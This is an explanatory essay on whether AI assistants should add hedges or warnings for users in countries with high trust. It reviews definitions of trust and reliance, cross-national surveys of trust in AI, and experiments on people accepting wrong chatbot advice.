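# Should AI assistants lower users' trust in societies where trust is high?

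## The proposal and what it assumes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini get some answers wrong, and users who trust them too much act on those mistakes. People in some countries trust more readily than people in others, so a developer might make its assistant sound less certain in high-trust countries, or have it urge users there to check its answers more often. Whether developers should do this depends partly on how people respond to such wording and partly on whether it is fair to treat users differently by country.

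Suppose two people with a fever, one in Oslo and one in Mumbai, ask the same assistant whether they can take paracetamol and ibuprofen together. For most adults, at ordinary doses, the answer is yes. The assistant says so plainly to the user in Oslo. It tells the user in Mumbai that the combination may be fine for many people, but that it could be mistaken and they should ask a pharmacist first. The medicine is the same in both cities. The developer added the doubt because it believes that Indian users accept what AI systems tell them too readily, and that one day the answer will be wrong. The extra wording might prevent harm when that happens, but in this case it sends a person with a fever to a pharmacy or persuades them to do without a medicine that would have helped.

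### Trust and reliance

Everyday speech uses "trust" for both an attitude and an action, but researchers separate the two. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people use autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, defines trust as an attitude. Applied to an assistant, it is the user's expectation that the assistant will help them reach their goals in a situation where it could let them down. Reliance is what the user then does, such as swallowing the tablet, sending the email or pasting in the code. Researchers can record reliance directly, but they usually have to ask users about trust.

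Trust and reliance are only loosely linked. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape how far a person trusts it, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and still leave it switched off because there is no time to engage it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, so a tired user can rely heavily on an assistant they only half trust.

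Overreliance means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

A hypothetical example shows why both overreliance and the rejection of correct advice should be counted. Suppose an assistant answers 100 medical questions, 90 of them correctly. If users follow every answer, they make ten errors, all from overreliance. Suppose the developer then hedges every answer, which leads users to reject a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones. They now follow eight wrong answers and reject 18 right ones, for a total of 26 errors. Trust and overreliance have both fallen, but users are worse off unless following a wrong answer does far more harm than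 rejecting a right one. A warning that led them to reject eight of the wrong answers and only two of the right ones would leave four errors.

Only the selective warning brings users closer to calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the assistant is on the task at hand, while the uniform hedge simply lowers trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, similarly argues that in high-stakes uses the aim should be to help people recognise when the system is reliable and adjust their trust to match, rather than to change their average level of trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which otherwise focuses on the harm that too much and too little trust can cause, acknowledges that high trust may do little harm where the AI is much more accurate than the user.

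### Three meanings of "high-trust society"

Political scientists and economists who speak of high-trust societies usually mean social trust, the belief that "most people can be trusted". Respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, choose between that statement and the view that one has to be very careful. The question is about people and doesn't mention computers or expertise. According to Our World in Data's *Trust*, more than 60% of respondents choose the trusting answer in Norway and Sweden, compared with fewer than 10% in Colombia, Brazil and Peru.

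Institutional trust is confidence in government, courts, media, business and similar bodies. Even within a single population, it varies a good deal from one institution to another. The OECD's *Trust steadies, but people still do not feel heard* (2026), based on a survey across mostly rich countries, found that people tend to trust the police, the courts and the civil service more than their national government. Justino and Samarin (2024), in *Social Cohesion and the Social Contract in Uncertain Times*, treat trust in people and trust in institutions as separate dimensions and describe a sharp worldwide decline in trust in institutions.

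Trust in AI is a stated willingness to rely on AI systems or share information with them. This meaning of trust is the closest to the proposal, and it can be high for reasons that have little to do with trust in other people or in government. For *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459, and 79.2% of the survey respondents said they would accept AI decisions. The researchers use the term "AI authority" for AI's legitimate power over what people do, even when those people have seen little evidence of what the system can do.

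Which users get the hedged answer depends on what the developer means by "high trust". A developer guided by Kapania and colleagues would add the doubt in Mumbai, while one guided by the World Values Survey would add it in Oslo. Neighbouring countries with similar reputations for trust can also differ in how much they trust technology. Lee and See cite a 2001 comparison of online shoppers in Finland, Sweden and Iceland. All three groups trusted a simple website, but the Finns were the most wary of a complex one and the Icelanders the most trusting.

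### How an assistant could apply the proposal

The simplest tool is the hedge, a phrase that signals uncertainty, such as "I think" or "it may be". Its opposite is the strengthener, such as "it is definitely". Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that readers take a statement with neither as a confident one, so an answer without either still signals confidence to the user in Oslo.

A self-correction prompt asks the user to check, reconsider, or answer first. An app might have the user in Mumbai type her own guess before showing her the assistant's answer. Researchers call the more demanding prompts cognitive forcing functions, which *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes as requiring people to engage with an explanation before they decide. Milder versions add friction, such as an extra click. The term "self-correction prompt" also covers messages in which the assistant re-examines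 its own answer, which may improve the advice without changing how much the user trusts it.

An uncertainty display uses a percentage, a label or highlighted text to show how likely an answer is to be right. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote that language models could not yet estimate this reliably. A percentage based on a bad estimate could mislead users about where to be careful.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) sorts methods for calibrating trust by how they work. Hedges and displays give the user information, while forcing functions make the user think. The paper also lists training, such as an introduction to what AI gets wrong, but a developer can offer that without changing the assistant's answers.

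A developer can apply any of these tools to every answer or only to doubtful ones. A hedge on every answer doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt. A country-level setting, meaning a rule that changes the assistant's behaviour for everyone in a country or language group, could work either way. It might add "I may be wrong" to everything the assistant tells Indian users, or it might flag answers below 90% confidence in India and below 70% in Norway. The second version puts warnings on the answers most likely to be wrong, provided the assistant is right more often when its confidence is higher.

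To apply such a rule, the assistant needs to know which population the user belongs to. It could go by the language of the message, which requires no personal data but is a poor guide to nationality, because Portuguese is spoken in both Brazil and Portugal, and the user in Mumbai may well write in English. It could go by location, taken from the internet connection, the phone's regional settings or the billing address, but then a Norwegian engineer on a work trip to Mumbai could get the answers meant for Indian users. Or the company that deploys the assistant could supply the information. A hospital chain knows something about its patients, and if it builds an app on another company's model, it normally writes standing instructions, which could state where the patients live and how cautious the wording should be. All of these methods identify a group, but none shows how much the particular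 person asking about ibuprofen trusts AI.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry about trusting machines too much is older than chatbots. Lee and See open with pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. They also cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of the opposite failure is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits. Lee and See asked how designers could make trust appropriate. Lowering trust across the board would have left the paper mills worse off.

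"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" (Lee and See, 2004) divides appropriate trust into three parts. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments, so that a user might rely on an assistant for translation but double-check it on drug doses. Adding the same hedge to every answer can shift a person's overall level of trust, which may improve calibration if that level was too high. It doesn't improve resolution or specificity, because it doesn't show the user which answers are more reliable.

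Lee and See also collected evidence that is awkward for the proposal. Several studies of trust between people had found that those who trust readily are no more gullible than others, and one found that they were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. A 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found something similar with machines. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, and thought this deserved further study. These are differences between individuals, mostly in laboratories, and may not hold between nations. Lee and See also warned that results on trust in automation may need fresh checking when researchers apply them to another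 culture.

Deliberately lowering trust is called trust dampening. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, took the idea from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples, which identified ways to repair trust when it was too low and dampen it when it was too high. In a team of people and robots, dampening is anything a robot does to reduce a teammate's excessive trust in it. The methods they list, which chatbot users will recognize, are warning that the robot may not perform well, expressing reduced confidence, adding caveats, stating limitations and asking for help.

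Their theory also covers when a robot should dampen trust, which depends on whether it predicts that it is about to disappoint its teammate. If it warns of a failure that then happens, the teammate is prepared. If it warns of a failure and then performs well, it has criticized itself needlessly, and de Visser and colleagues expect repeated false alarms to erode trust over time. If it fails without warning, it has to repair the damage afterwards. These are propositions for others to test, and the paper reports no experiment of its own on them. The robot dampens trust because it expects to fail at something in particular, whereas a country-level setting does so because of where the user lives. A user in Mumbai gets the warning whether or not the assistant is likely to be wrong about ibuprofen.

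A 2025 position paper by Ibrahim and colleagues takes up overreliance on language models and mainly argues that developers and researchers should measure it. Earlier experiments mostly had people judge a question, see a machine's advice and then give a final answer, so researchers could count how often people switched. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to score because a user may accept the assistant's argument but ignore its recommendation, take one sentence from a long answer, or absorb the assistant's framing over twenty turns. Many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as those about careers or relationships, also have no agreed right answer.

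For such cases the paper suggests judging reliance by outcomes. People would be overreliant if they relied on the model and didn't get the result they wanted, and underreliant if they failed because they didn't rely on it. This is probably the best anyone can do for career advice, but it would count someone who followed sound advice and had bad luck as overreliant. When a question has a known answer, as with the two painkillers, the older definition is clearer.

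Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence of harm is thin and often consists of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures. They also used three language models to label which of 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, involved people relying on AI without adequate checking. The number of such cases has grown as AI has spread, and their share of all incidents has not fallen over the decade. These reports are evidence that overreliance happens, but they can't be used to measure how often it happens or whether it is more common in trusting countries. The paper recommends remedies for users in general, including better-expressed uncertainty, friction at critical moments and user education.

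### Five claims

To get from this research to a different answer in Mumbai, a supporter of the proposal has to accept all of the following.

1. People in some societies trust AI more than people in others do. High social or institutional trust will serve only if it carries over to AI.
2. That trust produces reliance, so that people in those societies act on the assistant's answers more often. A survey answer alone does not establish this.
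3. The reliance exceeds what the assistant deserves. If the assistant is usually right, and more often right than the user or whatever else the user would have consulted, then following it most of the time is sensible.
4. Hedges, prompts and displays reduce overreliance at an acceptable cost in underreliance. How much cost is acceptable depends on the stakes, and will differ between a drug dose and a film recommendation.
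5. Developers may use these tools on a whole population. Someone could grant everything about trust and reliance and still object that the practice is paternalistic, or that it penalises people for their nationality.

Some alternatives to the proposal need fewer assumptions. A developer who hedged doubtful answers for everyone would not have to show that countries differ. The same is true if the assistant responded to signs of trust or reliance in each user, but the developer would then have to read those signs correctly and justify watching for them.

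## Surveys of trust in people, institutions and AI

A developer who adds doubt to an assistant's answers in Mumbai but not in Oslo is assuming that Indians trust AI more than Norwegians do. The largest international survey on the subject supports this assumption. It also shows a wider gap in trust in AI between Norway and Finland than between Norway and India, which is evidence against the idea that trust in AI follows a country's general reputation for trust.

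### The Melbourne survey

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting firm KPMG helped fund the study. The researchers recruited between 1,001 and 1,098 people per country through online panels and matched them to national statistics on age, gender and region.

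The survey measured trust with seven questions that begin "How willing are you to". One is about relying on information or content from an AI system, another about giving the system personal details so that it can do a task, and another about trusting AI systems in general. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (completely unwilling) to 7 (completely willing), with 4 as neutral.

In advanced economies, 39% of people were at least "somewhat willing" to trust AI, compared with 57% in emerging ones. The categories come from the International Monetary Fund, which classes China, Poland and Chile as emerging. Nigeria had the highest average, 5.3, followed by India at 5.2 and China at 5.0. Norway averaged 4.4, Denmark 3.8 and Sweden 3.7. Finland had the lowest average of the 47 countries, 3.2.

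The average scores are less extreme than the ranking. On this scale, 5 means "somewhat willing" to trust AI and 3 means "somewhat unwilling". The average Nigerian was slightly more than somewhat willing, and the average Finn was slightly less than somewhat unwilling. These results don't suggest that people in any country believe whatever AI tells them. Across the emerging economies, 43% of respondents were neutral or unwilling.

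The survey also covers more than chatbots. Before the trust questions, each respondent read about one of four randomly assigned subjects: generative AI (the category that includes assistants), AI that helps to diagnose patients, AI that helps managers to hire and promote, or AI in general. That leaves roughly 250 people per country who had something like ChatGPT in mind, and a percentage from a sample of that size can easily be off by six points in either direction. Trust varied somewhat by subject, with 44% of respondents worldwide willing to trust generative AI and 52% willing to trust AI in healthcare.

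Also, not all seven questions concern wrong answers. Among people who read about healthcare AI, 57% were willing to share information with it, but only 48% were willing to rely on what it told them. Hedging is meant to change how much people rely on an answer, and has little to do with whether they share their medical history. In Finland, half of respondents thought that AI provides a helpful service, but only a third thought it safe and secure to use. In Egypt, the figures were 83% and 72%. Some of the Finnish wariness is therefore about safety and security, which more hedging would not address.

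Gillespie and colleagues link the higher trust in AI in poorer countries to the benefits people get from it. In emerging economies, 82% said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones. The researchers suggest that AI may be more useful where it fills a gap, such as a shortage of doctors. If that is right, some of the extra trust is reasonable. A person with a fever and no pharmacist nearby has more to gain from an assistant that is usually right than someone who lives near a pharmacy. The survey doesn't show how much of the trust is excessive, because the researchers didn't measure the accuracy of the systems people had in mind.

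### Edelman's five countries

A more recent poll by the public relations firm Edelman gives a partial check. It surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that 87% of people in China trusted AI, as did 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the UK and 32% in the United States. Respondents rated how much they trusted the technology on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust.

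China ranks first and Brazil second in both surveys, well ahead of the three Western countries. Of those three, Germany has the most trust in Edelman's poll but the least in the Melbourne survey, where its average was 3.5, compared with 3.8 in the United States and 3.9 in the UK. A developer could therefore use either survey to justify a setting that treats China differently from the United States, but how a setting treated Germany relative to the United States would depend on which survey the developer used.

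Edelman also found large differences within countries. In the UK, 59% of people aged 18 to 34 trusted AI, compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over. That 41-point gap is larger than the 31-point gap between Brazil and the UK. In the United States, the figures for the same age groups were 40% and 23%, while in China age made almost no difference. Such differences are a difficulty for any country-level setting. A single rule for the UK, for example, would apply both to younger adults, most of whom trust AI, and to older adults, most of whom don't.

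The poll also fits the idea that people trust AI because it has been useful to them. In Brazil, Germany, the UK and the United States, Edelman compared people who said generative AI had improved their understanding of complex ideas with people who said it had made no real difference. Trust in AI was 36 to 45 points higher among those who said it had helped. This doesn't show whether the trust or the benefit came first, since people who already trust AI may be quicker to give it credit.

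### Do the three kinds of trust go together?

A survey of social or institutional trust can substitute for a survey of trust in AI only if both rank countries in roughly the same order.

The World Values Survey and its European counterpart measure social trust in most of the countries of interest. Institutional trust is harder to compare because the OECD's survey covers mostly rich countries, so it can't be used to compare Finland with Nigeria. The table instead uses a narrower measure from the Melbourne survey, which asked how far people agree that current laws and safeguards make the use of AI safe. In the social-trust column, "high" means that more than half of respondents say most people can be trusted, "low" means that fewer than a quarter do, and "middling" covers everything in between.

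| Country | Social trust | AI laws and safeguards are adequate (average, 1–7) | Trust in AI (average, 1–7) | Willing to trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Low | 5.2 | 5.3 | 79% |
| India | Low or middling, depending on the year | 5.3 | 5.2 | 76% |
| China | High | 5.2 | 5.0 | 68% |
| Brazil | Low (under 10%) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 55% |
| Norway | High (over 60%) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 54% |
| Colombia | Low (under 10%) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 45% |
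| Denmark | High | 3.7 | 3.8 | 41% |
| United States | Middling | 3.4 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Sweden | High (over 60%) | 3.3 | 3.7 | 36% |
| Finland | High | 3.3 | 3.2 | 25% |

Social trust is a very poor guide to trust in AI. Finland has some of the world's highest trust in other people, but the lowest trust in AI of the 47 countries surveyed. Nigeria has the opposite pattern, with low trust in other people and high trust in AI. Brazil and Norway have the same average trust in AI, although Norwegians are more than six times as likely as Brazilians to say that most people can be trusted. China is high on both kinds of trust, so trust in AI doesn't simply rise as social trust falls.

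A developer who relied on the World Values Survey would therefore make an assistant hedge most in places like Helsinki, where people are already warier of AI than anywhere else in the Melbourne survey, and would not try to lower users' trust in Lagos. These figures make Lee and See's example of Finnish online shoppers who were wary of a complex website in 2001 seem less unusual.

Confidence in AI laws and safeguards matches trust in AI much more closely. The ten countries rank in almost the same order on both measures, though the match is weaker in the other countries surveyed. Lithuanians, for instance, rate their safeguards as highly as Norwegians do but trust AI no more than Swedes do. Using this measure also saves little effort, because a developer who can ask people about AI regulation can just as easily ask them about AI.

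General trust in institutions is not a safe substitute for confidence in AI laws and safeguards, because people can trust their institutions and still doubt that they have dealt adequately with a new technology. Finland is usually counted among the countries where people trust the courts, the police and the civil service, yet its average score for the adequacy of AI laws and safeguards is 3.3, close to the lowest in the survey.

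Norway's lead over its neighbours probably has more to do with AI than with trust in general. In the Melbourne survey, 42% of Norwegians had some AI training or education, compared with 31% of Finns and 24% of Swedes. Norwegians were also the most likely in any advanced economy to know of a law or policy on AI, although only 32% did. Gillespie and colleagues suggest these as possible reasons for Norway's lead, along with wider use of AI at work and confidence in the government's use of it.

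### What the .62 means

The Melbourne team also used a statistical model of answers from about 46,500 people to examine four possible drivers of trust in AI. The institutional driver combines the belief that AI laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence that governments, companies, universities and hospitals will use AI in the public interest. The others are the benefits people expect, the risks that worry them, and how much they know about AI.

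The institutional driver had the largest coefficient, at .62, followed by expected benefits at .23, knowledge at .11 and perceived risks at −.08. Someone whose confidence in institutions is one standard deviation above average has more confidence than about 84% of respondents. The model predicts that her trust in AI will be .62 of a standard deviation higher than that of someone with average confidence in institutions who is the same on the other three drivers. That is a strong relationship by the standards of survey research.

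The .62 doesn't establish that people who trust their institutions trust AI, so we can't conclude from it that countries with trusted institutions are the ones to worry about. The driver is about institutions' handling of AI, and someone can trust the courts without having any view on that. One of the questions behind it is about whether there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with AI, which is close to a second question about trust in AI, so some of the .62 probably reflects overlap between the questions. Everyone also answered all the questions in a single sitting, so the model can't show that confidence in institutions causes trust in AI, as Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge.

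Even if the link between trust in institutions and trust in AI were real and causal among individuals, it need not hold between countries. In each of two imaginary countries, people who trust institutions score exactly one point higher on trust in AI than their compatriots who don't.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who trust institutions | 80% | 30% |
| Trust in AI among those people | 3.5 | 6.0 |
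| Trust in AI among everyone else | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Country's average trust in AI | 3.3 | 5.3 |

In both countries, people who trust institutions more also trust AI more, but the country with more institutional trust has much less trust in AI. This can happen because the countries differ in something else, such as how useful people find AI, what newspapers write about it, or how readily people choose the top of a survey scale. That other difference raises everyone's AI trust score in Country B by 2.5 points, which outweighs the one-point difference between people within the same country.

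The opposite mistake, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy, is to draw conclusions about individuals from country averages. Someone who saw only the top and bottom rows of this table would think that distrust of institutions leads people to trust AI, which is false in both countries. A developer makes a simpler version of this mistake by assuming that every user matches the national average. In the Melbourne survey, about a fifth of Nigerians were not willing to trust AI, and a quarter of Finns were willing to.

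The researchers fitted their model to all the countries together, so the .62 combines differences between people in the same country with differences between countries. The imaginary example shows how much the two can diverge.

### China's two assistants, and the AI doctor

One way to avoid the problem is to study a single country. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports a survey of 405 people in mainland China, conducted between February and April 2025. All had recently used at least one Chinese AI product and one foreign one, and they rated both DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, and ChatGPT. The questions on institutional trust covered the government's handling of AI, for instance whether its AI policies are "genuinely implemented, not merely for show".

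People with more institutional trust had more trust in both assistants, but the difference was larger for DeepSeek, the domestic assistant, than for ChatGPT, the foreign one. On a five-point scale of belief in the assistant's competence, people with low institutional trust gave DeepSeek 3.36 and ChatGPT 3.38, while people with high institutional trust gave them 3.81 and 3.62. The difference between the two groups was .45 for DeepSeek and .24 for ChatGPT. For emotional trust, such as feeling that the assistant understands one's needs, the differences were .48 and .14.

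This is evidence that trust in the government carries over to AI, at least among these users, but more to some assistants than to others. An American company can't assume that users who trust the Chinese government trust an American assistant to the same degree. A country-level setting might also have to vary by assistant, because the same hedge might be too strong for ChatGPT and too weak for DeepSeek.

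The effect is also modest. Institutional trust had a correlation of .28 with belief in an assistant's competence and .22 with emotional trust, so it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in either. These figures aren't directly comparable with the .62, which was calculated differently, but they suggest that the link is weaker when people rate a particular product. The sample was far from typical, because it leaned towards students and because people in mainland China generally have to get around restrictions to use ChatGPT. People there may also be guarded when answering survey questions about their government.

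*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the difference in acceptance of AI between 35 countries is due to the kind of people who live in them. It uses a survey from July and August 2023, in which 30,994 internet users said whether they agreed with statements such as "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor". On average across the countries, 45% would accept an AI doctor, 50% an AI teacher for their child, 61% a chatbot to talk through a minor mental health problem, and 76% an AI companion.

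The wording of the questions may partly explain this order. The companion was described as helping with "day-to-day tasks", so it sounds much like an ordinary assistant, and the mental health problem was a minor one, whereas the question about the doctor set no such limit. Whatever the effect of the wording, willingness to accept the AI doctor varied widely between countries, from 26% to 71%.

Trust in online information was the strongest predictor for all four roles. The researchers estimate that 30% of people with low trust in it would accept the AI doctor, compared with 55% of those with high trust. (Their description of the scale is inconsistent about which end means high trust, but they read the result this way throughout.) They didn't include trust in other people or in government, so the study can't show whether those matter less. Still, it makes sense that a person's view of a chatbot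 would be more closely related to their view of the internet than to their view of strangers.

Yankouskaya and colleagues then adjusted for these individual differences, along with gender, anxiety, loneliness, optimism and satisfaction with life, but this removed only about 28% of the variation between countries. Two men with the same scores on all these measures could still differ by nearly 30 percentage points in their predicted willingness if they lived in different countries. This supports the proposal's first claim, that countries differ. It also means that nobody has a good explanation for the differences, which makes it hard to predict how long they will last or whether a hedge would address their cause.

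### How far to believe the country figures

The Melbourne samples are least representative where trust in AI is highest. In India 87% of respondents had a university degree, and in Nigeria 78% did, compared with 35% in Finland. Respondents in Nigeria, Egypt and China were also more urban than the populations of those countries. This matters because education and income are associated with trust in AI. High earners in the survey were about twice as likely to trust it as low earners.

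Gillespie and colleagues repeated their comparisons with statistical controls for age and education, and the differences between countries remained. The controls help, but they can't account for the views of people who never join an online panel. The survey is therefore weak evidence about Nigerians in general, but better evidence about a developer's users, who are also online and probably also more educated than their neighbours.

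Translation is a smaller worry. Professional translators put the questions into each country's main languages, and different translators translated them back into English so that the researchers could compare the two English versions. This catches obvious mistakes but can't guarantee that a word means exactly the same thing everywhere. German, for example, uses *Vertrauen* for both "trust" and "confidence", which English speakers may treat as different things.

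People in some countries are more inclined to agree with survey statements regardless of content, or to choose the ends of a scale, which could make them look more trusting than they are. The Melbourne data contain hints of this. In India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, most people agreed that the regulation of AI was adequate, and most also agreed that there was too much of it. Those views are compatible, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern.

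A habit of agreeing can't fully explain the differences in trust, though, because it should raise scores for worry as well as trust. On a five-point scale of concern about the risks of AI, Nigeria scored 3.2 and China 3.1, while Finland scored 3.4 and France 4.0. In China 43% of people felt worried about AI, compared with 70% in Japan. The most trusting countries tended to be less worried, as one would expect if their trust is real. It is unclear how much a proper correction for answering style would narrow the two-point trust gap between Nigeria and Finland, but it seems unlikely to close it entirely.

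Trust in AI can also change quickly, which may be inconvenient for developers. The Melbourne team had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems had fallen from 52% to 43%. It fell from 43% to 21% in Japan and from 67% to 53% in Brazil. Brazilians were more willing than South Africans in 2022 but less willing two years later. These figures exclude generative AI, which the first survey didn't cover, and each round surveyed different people.

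Edelman, by contrast, found that trust in AI rose in all five of its countries between November 2023 and October 2025, by 2 to 14 points. The surveys' dates and questions differ, so both trends could be correct. Either way, a developer would need to keep measuring trust, because a country-level setting based on a survey from two years ago could easily be wrong.

### From trust to unchecked use

These findings don't show that people in trusting countries rely on AI more, or that they rely on it when it is wrong. The Melbourne survey's closest evidence comes from people who use AI at work. Of these, 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

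The 66% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes everyone who had ever used an answer without checking it. Only 42% said they did so sometimes or more often. Using an unchecked answer is also not the same as overreliance, since the answer may well have been right, and checking every routine email that an assistant drafts wastes time. On the other hand, people may be reluctant to admit to carelessness, so the true figure could be higher.

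Knowing the rate of unchecked AI use in each country would help assess the proposal, but the main Melbourne report doesn't give it. *Country Insights* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) provides two-page country profiles that include "complacent and inappropriate use" at work. In the main report, that category also includes uploading company data to public tools and presenting AI's work as one's own. A country could therefore score high because its office workers ignore the rules, even if they check every answer.

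There is better evidence about individuals. The Melbourne researchers modelled how often employees examine AI output critically, for instance by verifying it before use. Employees who trusted AI more did this less often (coefficient −.24), which is probably the best support in the surveys for the idea that trust makes people careless. But knowledge of AI had a larger effect in the other direction (.41), and people in the trusting countries also report more knowledge. According to the model, an employee one standard deviation above average on both would be slightly more critical than average, other things being equal. In India or Nigeria, knowledge of AI may therefore offset the effect of high trust, if people there know as much about AI as they say they do.

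Employees who had trained in AI were more likely than untrained colleagues to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), but also more likely to say that they usually engage critically with AI (53% against 40%). The gap in complacent or inappropriate use remained when the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI. Trained employees may check only the important answers, which would be sensible, or they may just be more aware of their own habits. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a questionnaire.

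Stated trust is also a weak predictor of how often people use AI at work. Its coefficient in the model of use was only .05 after the researchers controlled for knowledge, employer support and the other drivers. People use AI when they know how to and their workplace encourages it. Using a tool often is different from accepting a particular wrong answer, but the result is a reason for caution when inferring behaviour from an attitude scale.

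All these surveys record what people say they would do or remember doing. To find out who accepts bad advice, researchers have to give people bad advice and observe how they respond.

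## Experiments on who follows wrong AI advice

In American experiments, people who say they trust AI more also accept more of its wrong answers. It is less clear whether people in trusting countries also accept more wrong answers, because the experiments that compare countries measure how much people follow advice, not whether they catch its mistakes.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people a chatbot they could consult or ignore while solving logic puzzles. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants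 always typed in their own final answer.

The first experiment had 359 participants at a university laboratory. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny.

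The 80% is overreliance in the strict sense, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. But the same results suggest that even a poor assistant can help. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than people who worked alone. If people treated its advice the same way however often it was right, they would do as well as people who worked alone even if it were right only 36% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles.

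After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about how much they trusted AI. Those who reported more trust had opened the chat more often and accepted more of its wrong answers. Each extra standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, for example a 93% chance instead of 80%. People who did well on a short intelligence test were better at rejecting wrong answers, but trust had little correlation with those scores, so it wasn't simply a sign of weaker reasoning.

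This is the best experimental evidence that trust in AI leads to overreliance, but participants rated their trust only after using the chatbot, which weakens it. Someone might report trusting AI partly because they had just taken its answers to five puzzles without learning that some were wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) accurately reports that people who trust AI more are "substantially more likely to follow incorrect AI advice", but it doesn't follow that they would reject more wrong answers if a developer lowered their trust.

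The result also concerns trust in AI specifically. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, at one point calls it a finding about "general trust in technology", which is broader than the questions covered. Shaw and Nave didn't ask whether participants trusted strangers or their government, so the experiments give no reason to expect more overreliance in places where social trust is high.

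In the second experiment, participants with more trust in AI were more likely to follow the chatbot in general, not only when it was wrong. They therefore had more to gain from its correct answers as well as more to lose from its wrong ones. A developer who made such people less trusting would risk some of those gains.

### What payment and feedback changed

Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows that people can reject more wrong AI answers without rejecting more right ones. About half of the 450 online participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, 92% against 88%.

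That is close to what a good warning should achieve, but it is hard to copy. The participants received money and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. An assistant can also rarely provide feedback, because if it knew that its answer was wrong, it could give a better one.

Even with payment and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers. Each participant also had one puzzle without the chatbot, on which the paid group scored 64% and the unpaid group 42%. With wrong advice, these scores fell to 46% and 31%. The paid group lost more percentage points (18, compared with 11) because they would have solved more puzzles on their own. The harm from overreliance therefore depends on how good the user's judgement is, as well as on how often they defer.

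### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Without an assistant's wrong answer, a user with a real question would often have no answer at all. A user who isn't sure whether two painkillers are safe together might then ask a pharmacist. The assistant's wrong answer can do harm by persuading her that she doesn't need to.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and the model Step 3.5 Flash, which answered the questions wrong almost every time.

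One of the experiments had 843 participants in the United States. Among those who had no AI and no money at stake, 28% of responses were correct and 32% were refusals to answer, leaving 40% wrong. Among those who could ask the AI, 11% were correct and 2% were refusals, leaving 87% wrong. The share of wrong answers was 47 percentage points higher with the AI, about 30 points from fewer refusals and 17 from fewer correct answers.

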